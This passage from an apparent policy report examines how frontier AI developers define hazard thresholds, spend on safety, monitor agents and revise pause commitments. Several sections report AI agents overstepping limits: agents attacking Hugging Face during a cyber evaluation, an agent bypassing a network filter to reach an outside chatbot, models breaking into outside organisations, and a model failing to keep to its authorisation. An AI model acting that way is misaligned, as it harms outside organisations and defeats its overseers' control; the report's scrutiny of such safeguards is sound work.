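- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
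- being trusted and capable enough to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, research in fields such as AI itself

No level of cyber ability triggers the requirements of Anthropic's policy, although METR lists cyber operations among the hazards that an earlier version covered. Anthropic still works to prevent cyberattacks outside the policy, for example with classifiers that block requests for malware.

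Google DeepMind aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum abilities a model would need for each. In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels in some domains. The EU code requires companies that sign it to assess the four hazards it names and to look for others. METR quotes the code's rule that companies must set measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

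The three companies' lists also leave out broader social harms, such as environmental damage and unemployment. The experts in the 2025 survey put the probability of catastrophe from each of these two above 10 per cent, even with mitigations. A single developer may have little influence over either, which is a reason to leave them to governments but does not show that they are minor.

These lists change often. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment.

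### A few triggers or a full analysis

A short list of triggers helps a developer with limited resources by concentrating its specialists on a few tests that they can do well. It also lets outsiders check whether a company strengthened its security at the threshold where it promised to. Testing also has drawbacks. Anthropic once required a full assessment every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, so it doubled the interval to six months.

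The main disadvantage is that a company can miss hazards it did not think of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

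Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what the companies do, so the low scores are not direct evidence of unsafe conduct. The scoring also involved judgement, and it used the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite.

Triggers that seem well defined may also become unclear as a model approaches them. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed research by as much. The company admits that the threshold "has proven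 difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) had already found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that earlier threshold, but said such assessments were more subjective than it would like.

One alternative is a systematic search for hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends a method that engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. STPA stands for systems-theoretic process analysis, and it has four steps:

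1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Ask how each control action could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause that.

OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An analyst would ask what happens if the alert reaches nobody, if staff pause the wrong job, or if an agent does its damage in ten minutes. Testing the model's abilities would not reveal these failures, because they arise from how people and software work together.

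Such an analysis doesn't have to be enormous. Mylius cites a Google trial in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Finding these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If the engineers worked half-time, the trial took about 22 specialist-weeks, or 7 per cent of the 300 available in the opening case. But the trial was about reliability, and an analysis of frontier AI could take much longer. Five months is also twice as long as the developer has before its release, so the work would have to start well before a model was ready.

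A developer can combine the two approaches by running a full analysis every year or so to decide which hazards need triggers, and using the triggers to force action between analyses. If the analysis finds a serious hazard that nobody can yet measure, the developer could set a review date or name the kind of incident that would require action. OpenAI requires a tracked harm to be measurable, which could exclude such a hazard simply because nobody has built a good test for it.

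Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a mixed incentive. Precise commitments are easier to enforce, but a company can reduce its exposure to fines by naming fewer hazards and so making fewer commitments.

### What is known about spending

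No frontier developer's public accounts show how much it spends on each hazard. Anthropic came closest to opening its books when it applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, contains financial accounts that OpenAI does not yet have to publish. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026:

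| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access | Up to $0.64 billion | Up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

Safety research presumably falls in the last row. Anthropic treats its compute as one resource shared by all kinds of work and does not disclose how it decides the split.

The filing allows a rough test of what the company could afford. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion. In Gan's model, the safety share of compute rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent. An increase of that size would have taken about $0.9 billion of Anthropic's compute in six months, less than 1 per cent of its cash. The company also made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books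 on what it costs*, 2026). Money could become tighter if revenue stops growing, because *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for compute, chips and data centres over the next decade. But in late 2026, a lack of cash was a weak reason for Anthropic to refuse a safety measure.

A shortage of compute can limit safety work. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it can supply, and it had bought its existing capacity 12 to 18 months earlier. If its safety researchers need more at short notice, the compute has to come from another team or from customers. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue on average, so diverting a dollar's worth of their compute could reduce revenue by much more than a dollar. Taking the same amount from research on new models,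 which had a larger share of the compute than customers did, would lose little revenue immediately.

Spending figures would be hard to compare even if every company published them. One company might count security for a model's weights as safety spending while another counts it as ordinary business, because it protects both the public from thieves and the company's most valuable asset. The figures may also be shares of different totals. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent for monitoring, for instance, is a share of only the inference compute being monitored. Accounts also leave out what a company gives up by delaying a model or refusing a customer's request. Staff transfers show how a safety team grew, but not how large it was.

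The size of a percentage pledge depends on which total it refers to. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give a new "superalignment" team 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured, over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled, for example, the pledged amount would be only 5 per cent of the new total.

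The team does not seem to have received even that. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that its share never came close to 20 per cent. These accounts come from unnamed sources and a leader who resigned over the company's priorities, and OpenAI published no figures to confirm or refute them. A developer that makes such a pledge should say which total the percentage refers to, over what period, and who will check it.

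Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters, one that did at least as well as all the outsiders who had taken part in its reward programme for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this work on 6 October. Goals like this let the public see what the spending achieved, though Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

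### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company had promised to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level of capability.

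A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 made the promise depend on competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The current version has three parts:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead.
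- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to.

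Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise by making this change, but no money or time. No particular incident prompted the change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

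Anthropic is therefore claiming that it might have to rule out a pause because of what its rivals would do, not because it lacks money or staff. This is plausible for a year-long pause, but much less so for one of a few weeks. The policy would have been more informative if Anthropic had decided in advance how much of its lead it would give up for a given reduction in risk, instead of promising to delay only while it has a "significant" lead.

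Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy by November. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, the policy's promises about competitors would now apply to a real model.

### Moving staff and delaying a model

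Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to other work in spring 2026, before it disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. The engineers' new work included reliability, which paying customers also want, so the company didn't give up new product features purely for safety. The move shows that a developer can redirect general engineers within months, even if expert reviewers remain scarce.

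Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic made a second transfer of staff in November. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

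Anthropic said it had delayed training because it had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first, and needed time to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights. It said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. By then it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry because, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American developers. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would use up half that lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete halt to AI development because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

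The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's safety resources were not fixed. Anthropic found more than 100 skilled people and at least six weeks without a crisis forcing it to, and its pausing policy apparently did not require the delay. Mowshowitz had interpreted the October share filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and the delay is evidence against at least the strongest version of that view. However, delaying may have been easier than usual because OpenAI had also slowed its work that autumn. Anthropic also benefited commercially, because the secure computing clusters it built make it harder to steal its underlying technology as well as its dangerous models.

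Outsiders disagree about how much Anthropic's other sacrifices reveal about its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to the company's weakened policy on pausing and its massive internal spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied with a list that included strict biology filters, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were significant sacrifices, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of the company's decisions. Even a large sacrifice doesn't necessarily show that the company acted for the sake of safety.

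### OpenAI's pauses and withdrawn release

OpenAI devoted more resources to safety after an accident. When it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In August, it announced a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest planned run in response to both the attack and the evidence about Astra's cyber abilities.

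The change in OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest evidence of how much safety work a developer can take on. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor some other work that used tools. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-based tests of models at least as capable as its Sol model, and it later extended this to every use of Astra with tools. Within weeks, the company had accepted the overhead of monitoring much more of its work.

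OpenAI could presumably have done some of this before July. The earlier gap seems to have resulted less from a lack of compute than from ranking some kinds of work too low, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the danger was harder to see in advance. But a developer that leaves out a precaution because other work seems more dangerous should not later say it lacked the resources to take it.

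OpenAI announced another pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

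Shortly afterwards, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned that autumn, though this was probably the value of an upgrade rather than of a whole product, because the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

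OpenAI shelved the release once it considered the danger serious enough, which shows that it could change a release date despite what executives had told worried employees. It doesn't show that the company could delay every model indefinitely without losing customers, investors or staff, or that it would have acted as firmly without the publicity that followed the attack.

Most of the extra effort at both companies went into security, monitoring and alignment, which also protect the companies themselves. The IBM teams likewise prioritized risks that threatened their products. A hazard such as mass manipulation would be a harder test, because most of the victims might be outsiders, the damage could build up slowly, and neither company's main framework has a threshold for it that would require action.
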